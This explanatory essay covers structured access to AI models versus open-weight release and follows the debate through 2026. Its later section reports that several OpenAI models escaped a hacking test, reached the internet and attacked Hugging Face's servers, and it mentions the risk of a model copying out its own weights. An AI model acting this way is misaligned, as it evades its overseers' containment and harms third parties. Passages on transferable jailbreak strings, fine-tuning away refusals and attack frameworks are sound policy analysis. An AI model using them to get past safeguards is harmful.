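# Structured access to AI models: the case for and against it, and how commercial incentives and technical change could alter it

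## What structured access is and where the idea came from

Structured access means letting people use an AI model without giving them a copy of it. The developer keeps the model on computers that it or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it through an interface that limits what they can do with it. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, named the practice in a book chapter. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of that chapter, places structured access between publishing a model for anyone to download and not sharing it at all.

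In 2023, for example, a programmer who wanted an app to answer questions could buy the answers from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* includes a sample request a few lines long, with a secret key tied to the customer's account, the name of a model, and the question "What is the OpenAI mission?" The app sent the request over the internet to a machine in Microsoft's cloud, where the model computed a reply and returned the text. The price was $0.002 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The programmer could ask again but did not receive a copy of the model.

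### Weights, hosting and downloads

The programmer doesn't have the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples so that it behaves differently. Fine-tuning can make a model better at legal drafting, but it can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

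A hosted model is one whose weights stay on machines belonging to the developer or its cloud partner. The programmer's app reached the model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another. A chatbot website also gives access to a hosted model, but through a page built for people. A withheld model is one that nobody outside the developer can use.

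An open-weight model is one whose developer has posted the weights for anyone to download. Many people call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the narrower term because most of these releases leave out the training code and data. Some also have stricter licences than open-source software normally does. Meta's Llama models are an example of both.

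Being allowed to download a model is of little use without the hardware to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. They estimated that those chips cost about $200,000, not including servers, and that the chips for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, cost $256,000. Much smaller models can run on a personal computer, including some that DeepSeek made by distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities.

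Someone without the hardware can rent it, or pay a company that hosts an open-weight model and charges by the token. Using a hosted model looks just like the 2023 request, in which the user sends a key and a question and gets a reply. But it is structured access at most in a thin sense, because a customer who dislikes the host's rules can take the same weights to another host.

### The definition and its two kinds of control

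In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) defined the term as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The interaction should prevent the user from doing harm with the system, deliberately or accidentally, and from getting around those restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

Shevlane called the restrictions on harmful use "use controls". They determine who may use a model, for what, and with which of its capabilities. Some are built into the software, as when the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or adds a second model that filters the output. Others are procedural, meaning that they are part of the process of getting access. A developer that does not want its language model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software control, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use the model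 for diagnosis, which is a procedural one. Google combined the two in its Cloud Vision API, where face recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities and was available only to customers Google approved.

Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version of it. Use controls work only if users cannot do this. For example, if a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malicious software and then publishes the weights, any recipient can fine-tune the refusals out. If the developer has also published the training code and data, the recipient can retrain the model without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Vetting customers does not help either, since someone the developer rejected can get a copy from somebody who vets no one.

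Keeping the weights on a server is the most obvious barrier of this kind, but a thief may still break in and copy them. A customer may also collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation by distillation, so Shevlane suggested limiting how many queries each user can send. The definition also allows some changes to a model. A customer can send training examples through the API and have the developer fine-tune a version on its own servers, after checking that the change is acceptable. The customer can then use the customised model without having its weights.

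The word "prevent" in the definition is best read as describing an aim, because almost nothing would fit the definition if it required success. If some users get around a hosted model's filters with prompts, the developer is still practising structured access, but doing it poorly.

### A model as information and as a tool

The definition rests on the observation that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of model weights, and with the right computer they can also use it to draft an essay or sort social media posts. A developer who publishes the file gives away both the information and the tool. Structured access lets people use the tool without learning enough to rebuild it. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

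Similar ideas exist outside AI. Some biological laboratories print DNA sequences to order. A sequence that is useful in research could in principle help someone build a biological weapon, so the laboratories screen each order and don't give customers the printer. Another similar idea is "structured transparency", which means revealing one fact while hiding the rest. The usual example is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without showing anyone what else is in it. Shevlane wanted a term for governing what people can do, rather than what they can know.

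When the chapter appeared, the debate among AI researchers was mostly about "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings a careful laboratory should publish and which it should withhold. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow, partly because withholding selected information cannot separate good uses of a model from bad ones. The chapter focused on how developers should structure access to the technology.

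In principle, a developer could do this even with software that runs on the user's own machine. Researchers have proposed encrypting weights so that a model works well only with a secret key, and building models whose performance collapses if anyone alters the weights. A self-driving car might need a local model of this kind because it cannot count on a good internet connection. Shevlane called this approach an uphill struggle and treated the hosted model as the standard form of structured access, because hosting lets the developer watch how people use the model, change the rules later, and cut off customers who break them.

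### Where it sits among the ways to release a model

Developers have more than three options, and several authors have tried to put them in order. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, API access, downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar list of seven levels. The table below uses those seven, takes its last example from Solaiman, and adds a column that applies Shevlane's definition.

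| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example | Can it be structured access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | No, the model is withheld |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular application | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes, if the developer controls the changes |
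| Open-weight | Download the model, run it and alter it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Hardly |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, under a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | Hardly |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | No |

Access stops being structured once the weights leave the developer's control. Solaiman thought APIs were well suited to structured access for much the same reason, because the developer can track and rate-limit activity and a user is unlikely to end up with a modified copy of the model.

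Only Solaiman's list includes staged release, which fits awkwardly there because it describes a timetable more than a kind of access. Solaiman also separated the level of access from who gets it. A developer can open a chatbot, an API or a download to the public, or gate it, which means letting in only people the developer approves.

### Testing the definition

A free chatbot usually qualifies as structured access. The definition doesn't depend on price or on how easy it is to sign up. If the developer trains the model to refuse some requests, monitors for abuse and keeps the weights private, both kinds of control are present, even if the procedural ones are slight.

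A paid API that anyone can join qualifies as structured access on the same terms, but charging for access does not control how people use the model. A company that sold unlimited answers to anyone, with no usage rules or monitoring, would not meet the first half of the definition, even if it hosted the model and had a sound business reason to guard the weights. API access and structured access are therefore closely related in practice but not the same.

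A gated download mostly fails to control how a model is used or shared. The developer screens people before giving them the file, but afterward it can't see what they do with it or stop them from passing on copies. Solaiman called gating an unreliable technical mechanism for downloadable models, but acknowledged that it still creates some obstacle. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, and they leaked 12 days into the hosted phase.

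A developer can forbid certain uses of a model through its licence. Shevlane set such legal methods aside, noting only that developers could combine them with technical ones. If the model is downloadable, the licence gives the developer grounds to complain, and perhaps to sue, but does not stop the use itself. Sources also disagree about how much such terms matter when classifying a model's openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the language model BLOOM one step short of fully open because of its use restrictions, whereas Solaiman counted it among the most prominent fully open systems.

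Sharing a model only with partners is structured access for very few users if the partners send requests to a model on the developer's servers. If they receive the weights, it is a gated download, and the developer must rely on their discretion. For everyone else the model is withheld, as was at first the case with the model that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave to "a small group" of organisations under its Project Glasswing in April 2026.

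### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

The practice of structured access predates the term and grew out of an experiment with a different approach. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI declined to release the full model and released a much smaller version instead. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited fears that people would use the full model to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam.

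Larger versions followed in stages. OpenAI gives the sizes as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It staged the releases to leave time between them for studying risks and benefits, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Meanwhile, four partner research institutions examined the unreleased full-size model. OpenAI released the full model on November 5, 2019, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that day.

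By then the case for holding it back had weakened. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. By August, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2.

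Shevlane did not consider any of this structured access, for two reasons. Model size is a crude control, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses. People could also modify whichever version they had downloaded. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an OpenAI partner, demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models on four ideological positions, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy, and the resulting models could generate propaganda for each. OpenAI had practised selective disclosure, in which it chose what information to publish and when but kept no control over the tool afterwards.

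### The GPT-3 API of 2020

OpenAI kept control of its next models, the GPT-3 family, and in June 2020 opened an API to them, at first as a private trial for customers it had approved. It required a review of every application before it went live (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was and who its end users would be. The company said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation.

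As Shevlane describes the rules, OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts, and banned others. It was wary of open-ended chatbots but would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build such a bot by placing each user's question in a fixed template of sample exchanges, including one that declined a question about politics. GPT-3 would tend to follow the examples. Since every template passed through OpenAI's servers, the company could in theory notice if the developer later let the bot answer a broader range of questions than promised.

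OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over publication. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that models this large were so expensive and difficult to run that few besides big firms could use them if they were published. The third was the risk of misuse. OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the models, and an API let it widen access gradually and adjust it if something went wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that the laboratory had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API and had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

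It is hard to say how much each motive mattered, because a single arrangement served them all. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, again cited both revenue and the ability to respond to misuse. Shevlane accepted that the motives were partly commercial but still used GPT-3 as the leading early example of structured access. That seems right, since the definition depends on the purpose of the controls, and a developer can want them for more than one reason.

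### From reviewing applications to checking identities

API access has since become the normal way to sell leading models. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that it was the most common form of release among the notable models of 2025. The careful vetting of customers did not spread with it. On November 18, 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped its waiting list, letting developers in supported countries start experimenting at once, although it still reviewed applications before they went live. It ended that review on March 1, 2023, the date of a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced. OpenAI credited improvements in its automated monitoring of traffic after launch, which replaced human review of each product beforehand.

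Some screening has returned as identity checks. Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (2025) reported in April that year that organisations would need to show a government-issued ID to use some of OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification* now covers checks on businesses as well as individuals, and customers who fail them keep their existing access. In June 2026, Anthropic announced ID checks for some users, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits these checks to "a few use cases" and certain capabilities.

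Tiered access is now the closest equivalent to the old GPT-3 reviews. A developer gives different users different capabilities or safeguards and reserves the less restricted levels for people it has vetted. In cybersecurity, Anthropic runs three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and adjusts its models' safeguards for each. Independent researchers can apply for the first, but the other two are open only to organisations that use the API or an enterprise plan. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this kind of selective access as the strategy the leading laboratories were converging on for their most cyber-capable models, which they intended to both control and sell.

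## The case for controlled access

Developers host models partly because they want to charge for them. Safety is another reason to host them, as Shevlane argued in the chapter that introduced structured access. Capable models have both harmful and beneficial uses. A developer cannot separate the two by publishing only some parts of a model, and it can never take back what it has published. Hosting avoids both problems and preserves most of the benefit that the public would lose if the developer kept the model to itself.

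### Publishing only part of a model

Shevlane describes AI as "dual use" on two levels. People can use a general model for good or harm as it is, and they can also adapt for harm a model that its developer built only for good purposes. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers did the latter, repurposing ordinary pharmaceutical software to help design chemical weapons.

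A cautious developer might therefore publish a model with something left out. Shevlane objected that this works for facts but not for know-how. A government can, for example, reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts about them secret. But know-how has both good and bad applications, and there is no "sweet spot" at which people know enough for only the good ones, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it however they like.

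Shevlane's example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained at Microsoft on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. They had filtered offensive language out of the training data, but the chatbot still sometimes produced toxic replies, so they published the model and the training code but withheld the code that generates text. The chatbot couldn't reply without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could get it working, and it could still produce toxic replies. Shevlane allowed that people who went to that trouble might be more responsible on average, but thought this a very imprecise way to control use. Withholding the code was hardly an obstacle by 2023, when Seger and colleagues noted that ChatGPT could write such code.

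Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration site with toxicity controls. This was much closer to structured access, because they chose the users and ran the controls themselves.

Controlled access withholds parts of a finished model, but a developer can also try to prevent the model from learning a dangerous ability. Stability AI did this with later versions of Stable Diffusion by removing inappropriate images from the training data, after users found they could disable the original safety filter by deleting a single line of code. This helps only if the developer can tell in advance which data to remove, and users may still be able to restore the ability by fine-tuning.

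### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase from his book quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

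Shevlane argued that hosting helps with this. If a developer learns that its model is doing serious damage, it can withdraw the model or limit what it does. Researchers can also study the model through the interface, so evidence builds up while the developer can still change course.

A developer that has published the weights can do neither. It can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch. Seger and colleagues pointed out that people have less reason to update a model than ordinary software. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety patch for a model often removes an ability. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art would rather keep the old version, and so would a criminal who has found a useful flaw.

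Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already made with it, and it gets harder as businesses come to depend on the model. Collingridge also had a wider worry about technologies that need long lead times, a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. His case studies included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He preferred systems of many small units, which are cheap to correct. A handful of companies running giant data centres look more like the technologies he distrusted than the flexible arrangements he favoured, quite apart from the power this gives the companies. Hosting may therefore make a mistaken reliance on hosts harder to reverse, even though it helps correct mistakes with individual models.

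### What people can get without the weights

Hosting a model would have little advantage over withholding it if users got nothing useful from it. Shevlane pointed out that researchers had already learned much about GPT-3 through its API, including how truthful its answers were and what biases it had. People can sometimes benefit from a model without using it themselves. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein structures from the COVID-19 virus, without building them an interface to the model. Seger and colleagues imagined a drug-discovery system that could also find new toxins. A few people could run it under tight control while others benefited from the medicines.

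DNA synthesis laboratories are a good comparison. They screen orders and keep the DNA printer themselves, and most of their customers want only the DNA, just as most language model users want only the answers.

In other respects, the comparison with DNA synthesis makes hosting look like a stronger safeguard than it is. A DNA order contains the whole sequence, so the laboratory can examine exactly what the customer will receive, but a question to a language model may reveal very little about its purpose. Defenders and attackers ask about software flaws in the same words, and a patient attacker can spread a project over many harmless-looking questions. Customers can also train another model to imitate the hosted one from its answers, a technique called distillation, whereas they can't build a DNA synthesizer from the samples they buy.

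Screening DNA orders also stops working once customers have their own synthesis machines. Shevlane mentioned calls to build locks into these machines as they become more common. The equivalent in AI would be downloadable models that resist tampering, which are hard to make.

Hosting is also expensive. Shevlane acknowledged that many academic laboratories could not afford the infrastructure and suggested a shared platform, a "GitHub for structured access". It would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities. Without something like this, a small laboratory with a risky model can only publish it or withhold it.

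### Seger and colleagues on the most capable models

The most thorough attempt to weigh publication against its alternatives came in 2023 from Seger and colleagues, a large group led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They examined models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental tasks, and the "extreme" risks such models might pose, meaning serious physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Their examples included help with biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

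Publishing a model lets users strip out its safeguards, and it can also help them attack other models. Researchers working with two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, found strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Cost is not much of a barrier either. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour.

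Supporters of open source reply that publication helps defenders more than attackers, as it often has with software. Seger and colleagues answered with a framework from earlier work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in which the balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will join the search for fixes, and whether good fixes exist and spread. For ordinary software, these factors favour defenders. Attackers can often find the bugs themselves, and a patch usually solves the problem and reaches users automatically. With AI models, developers often can't tell what inside the model causes a fault, their fixes tend to be partial, and the fixes may never reach people who have downloaded a copy. Seger and colleagues concluded that publishing AI tends to favour attackers, but called this conclusion "tentative" because the balance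 will differ from model to model.

They then took three benefits that people claim for open source and asked how else one might get them.

| Benefit | What publication adds, according to Seger and colleagues | Alternatives they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Helps most with complex safety problems, less with simple bugs | Staged release through an API; deeper access for auditors and testers; rewards for reporting safety flaws |
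| Faster progress | Helps most with new applications, less with safety research and frontier capabilities | Plug-ins that the developer reviews; research APIs; downloads for vetted partners; prizes for safety breakthroughs |
| Wider control over AI | Gives outside developers more say over applications, but the public little say over rules | Citizens' assemblies; public benefit corporations; regulation |

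Anyone can use published weights without asking, but each of these alternatives needs somebody to set it up, pay for it and choose who takes part. The paper partly acknowledged this weakness. A laboratory that picks its own auditors may pick friendly ones.

Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to publish later, as society grows more resilient and safeguards improve. They did not claim that any model of 2023 was already too dangerous, and said that open source had done much more good than harm so far. They wanted developers to assess the risks before each release, including what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model, and governments to enforce this where the stakes were high. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and context.

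### What developers said in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI did an assessment of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, in August 2025. OpenAI warned in the accompanying documentation that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers simulated such an attack by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in hacking contests. The fine-tuned versions were still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that had fallen short of the company's "High" risk level in both fields.

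This is probably the best use of the argument for controlled access, because it measures what is otherwise a general worry. But such a test measures only what the testers could do at the time. If someone discovers a better fine-tuning method a year later, it will work on the same weights.

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, thought the warnings could lead to rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Seger and colleagues had worried about the same thing in 2023.

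Two days after that report, OpenAI, Google, Meta and many other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions. The signers conceded that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still opposed a ban, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. So both sides largely agree that publication is irreversible, but disagree about how much that should count. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

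Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on July 27. Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", he wrote, and those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought open weights could pose a greater risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. But he called this secondary to his main concern, that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful models. That risk is the same whether or not anyone publishes the models.

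Amodei asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's signers about defence. He feared that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

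Anthropic therefore doesn't favour restricting open-weight models as a class, though its proposals could restrict some of them. A mandatory test that can stop a release would probably stop more open releases than hosted ones, because a fair test of an open model has to allow for everything users might do to it. Action on chips and distillation would also slow Chinese companies that publish their weights. How restrictive these measures would be depends on the thresholds regulators set, and Amodei's post doesn't propose any.

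### Users whom hosting serves badly

The claim that hosting preserves most of the benefit holds for someone who wants help with an essay, but it is much less convincing for a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, or for a team without a reliable connection. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), replying to Anthropic, listed sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. Commey (2026) added in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that price or eligibility rules can shut people out of hosted access. Commey's mathematical model of release decisions includes privacy, portability and local control among the benefits. It compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted publication, and each comes out best under some assumptions.

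In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to use a commercial model to help investigate a break-in on its servers. The model's safety guardrails blocked the work, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, so Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China.

Better hosting could have solved that problem, for instance by vetting Hugging Face beforehand and giving it a less restricted model. Hosts can also reduce the privacy problem, and Shevlane thought they could monitor for abuse without exposing everything users type. They can offer fine-tuning, but deeper modification is harder to provide, and Seger and colleagues accepted that research into a model's inner workings needs full or nearly full access. Hosting also doesn't help users who have no connection. It may well preserve most of the total benefit across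 all users, but some users get almost none, including people doing defensive and scientific work that the argument is supposed to protect.

### Harm without a harmful user

The break-in at Hugging Face raises a different difficulty because no criminal customer was behind it. OpenAI disclosed that several of its most advanced models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's servers.

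Vetting customers, filtering their requests and closing their accounts address misuse through the interface, but not harm that a model causes on its own initiative from inside the developer's systems. Keeping the model private would not prevent such harm either, since developers test even models they don't intend to share. Seger and colleagues mentioned a worse but, in their view, more speculative possibility, that a model might copy its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control. The developer could then no longer restrict access by hosting the model itself.

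A developer can therefore control every user and still not have a safe model. That is not a reason to publish the model, because someone else's copy could misbehave in the same way and the developer could not switch it off. Amodei's proposal goes further than Shevlane's argument here, because it would test closed models for alignment problems as well as for their usefulness to attackers. However, the attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so developers would also need to contain the models they are testing.

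## The case for publishing model weights

Supporters of publishing model weights point out that some users need their own copy of a model, such as a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company or a security team whose model provider blocks its work. They also argue that open models keep the AI market competitive and that wide scrutiny makes AI safer. Whether these benefits justify a release depends largely on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

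### What people gain from having a copy

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five distinctive properties of open-weight models. More people can access them, and users can customise them more deeply and run them on their own machines. The developer can't recall copies, and it can't see or moderate what people do with them. Users benefit from this loss of recall and monitoring, though opponents usually treat it as the main danger.

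Someone with a model's weights can modify it in more ways than a host's fine-tuning service allows. They can prune it, which means deleting parts that contribute little, or quantise it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A bank can fine-tune its copy on customers' records without showing them to anyone outside the bank.

Each organisation that builds on an open-weight model can also set its own limits on what the model may do, whereas the developer of a hosted model sets the limits for everybody. Researchers who simulate human behaviour, for example, may need a model to produce toxic speech, which most hosted models would suppress.

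A downloaded model keeps working after its developer stops offering it. Companies regularly retire their hosted models, and nobody can then rerun experiments that relied on them. Governments can interrupt access too. In the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought it reasonable after that to worry about official limits on open models. No government could have withdrawn copies on other people's computers in the same way.

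These advantages have limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues pointed out themselves. Developers of open-weight models generally don't see how people use them, so they lack the feedback that helps hosts improve their products. As users customise a model, their versions diverge, which makes it harder to share costs. Scientists often need more than the weights. Without the training data, they can't trace a bias to its origin or check whether a model did well on a test because it had already seen the questions.

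### Competition, scrutiny and the letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies made the case for publishing model weights to American policymakers in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft published. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X to oppose a possible ban on Chinese models. The letter itself doesn't mention China.

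The signers argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. Organisations could use cheap, specialised models for routine work, save the most powerful ones for hard problems, and avoid depending on a single provider. The signers asked the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also wanted it to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower legal and commercial measures.

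At first, 25 companies signed the open-weights letter, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. Noqta's *Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta Sign Open-Weights Letter as Washington Weighs Restrictions* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. By August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. No major Chinese developer was on the list either. Many of the signers sell chips, rent out computing power or host open-weight models for a fee, so they stand to earn money if more people use such models.

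Advocates' claim that publishing weights helps competition is sound for companies that build applications. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models took computing time worth about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices, an expense avoided by businesses that download the models. But they did not expect open weights to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

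They also hoped that open weights would reduce "monoculture", in which many products depend on the same model and fail together. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks of 2018 posed a similar problem, threatening computers everywhere because so many used processors from Intel or based on ARM's designs. Models that businesses customise for themselves might fail in more varied ways. But if they all start from the same popular model, they may all inherit its flaws.

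On safety, the signers argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while a large community can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. They compared this to open-source software. Outsiders can test an open model more freely, but finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a fix that reaches every copy, as Seger and colleagues had warned. The signers gave no data on how often outside scrutiny has made models safer.

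Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the more modest claim that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That claim is easier to defend because thieves can break into a host and users can get around its filters. The investigation at Hugging Face also lends some support to the signers' point that defenders need capable models.

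### Marginal risk, step by step

Criminals can download the same open models as hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues drew on threat modelling, a method from computer security, to design a six-step test of how much open models add to a particular kind of misuse. One example was automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses a tool to search software for flaws.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. In this case they range from lone hackers to states.
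2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had "fuzzers", which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. They also had a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw and defenders have to cover them all.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, scan their own software with similar tools, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
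4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with one. A host could in theory watch for such use, but it would struggle to tell attackers from security staff doing their jobs.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models had already helped a fuzzer to test more code, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also know their own systems better than attackers do.
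6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same steps to sexualised images of real people who have not consented to them, they found a "considerable" marginal risk, with real victims. Such images existed before open models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But a fine-tuned open model lets someone without any skill make images of a particular person, and users can easily get around its safeguards. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Authorities and platforms can only act against the images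 and the models that people have tailored to make them.

How much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. An open model adds more risk compared with a hosted model that refuses such questions, provided users can't get around the refusals.

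Each capable open model also becomes the baseline for judging the risk added by the next. A series of releases can therefore raise the total risk a good deal even though each looks harmless compared with the one before. To avoid this, a developer would have to compare its model with a world without the earlier releases, which is much harder to study.

### What the evidence showed in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Four of the seven contained no evidence of marginal risk. These four covered cybersecurity (the paper by Seger and colleagues), disinformation, biological weapons and spear-phishing, which means sending scam messages tailored to the victim.

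Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study could still be right, but it was not enough to show that open models had made society less safe. By the same logic, the gap in the evidence did not show that open models were harmless, and a developer could not have cited it as a safety test.

OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss in 2025 came closer to meeting the framework's requirements. The comparison with o3 was incomplete, though, because attackers could not necessarily use all of o3's abilities through an interface that OpenAI controlled.

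### Attacks with open models in autumn 2026

The biggest change since 2024 is that investigators have seen attackers use these models on a large scale. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that attackers were pairing hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers offer illicit access to hosted models.

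These frameworks give a language model the tools to break into computers and a planner that divides the work among several agents. The most prominent is ARTEX, which its developer released in July 2026 and described as a tool for authorised security tests. It has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on attackers' installations. It attributed this to the models' capabilities, fairly low price and lack of visible guardrails.

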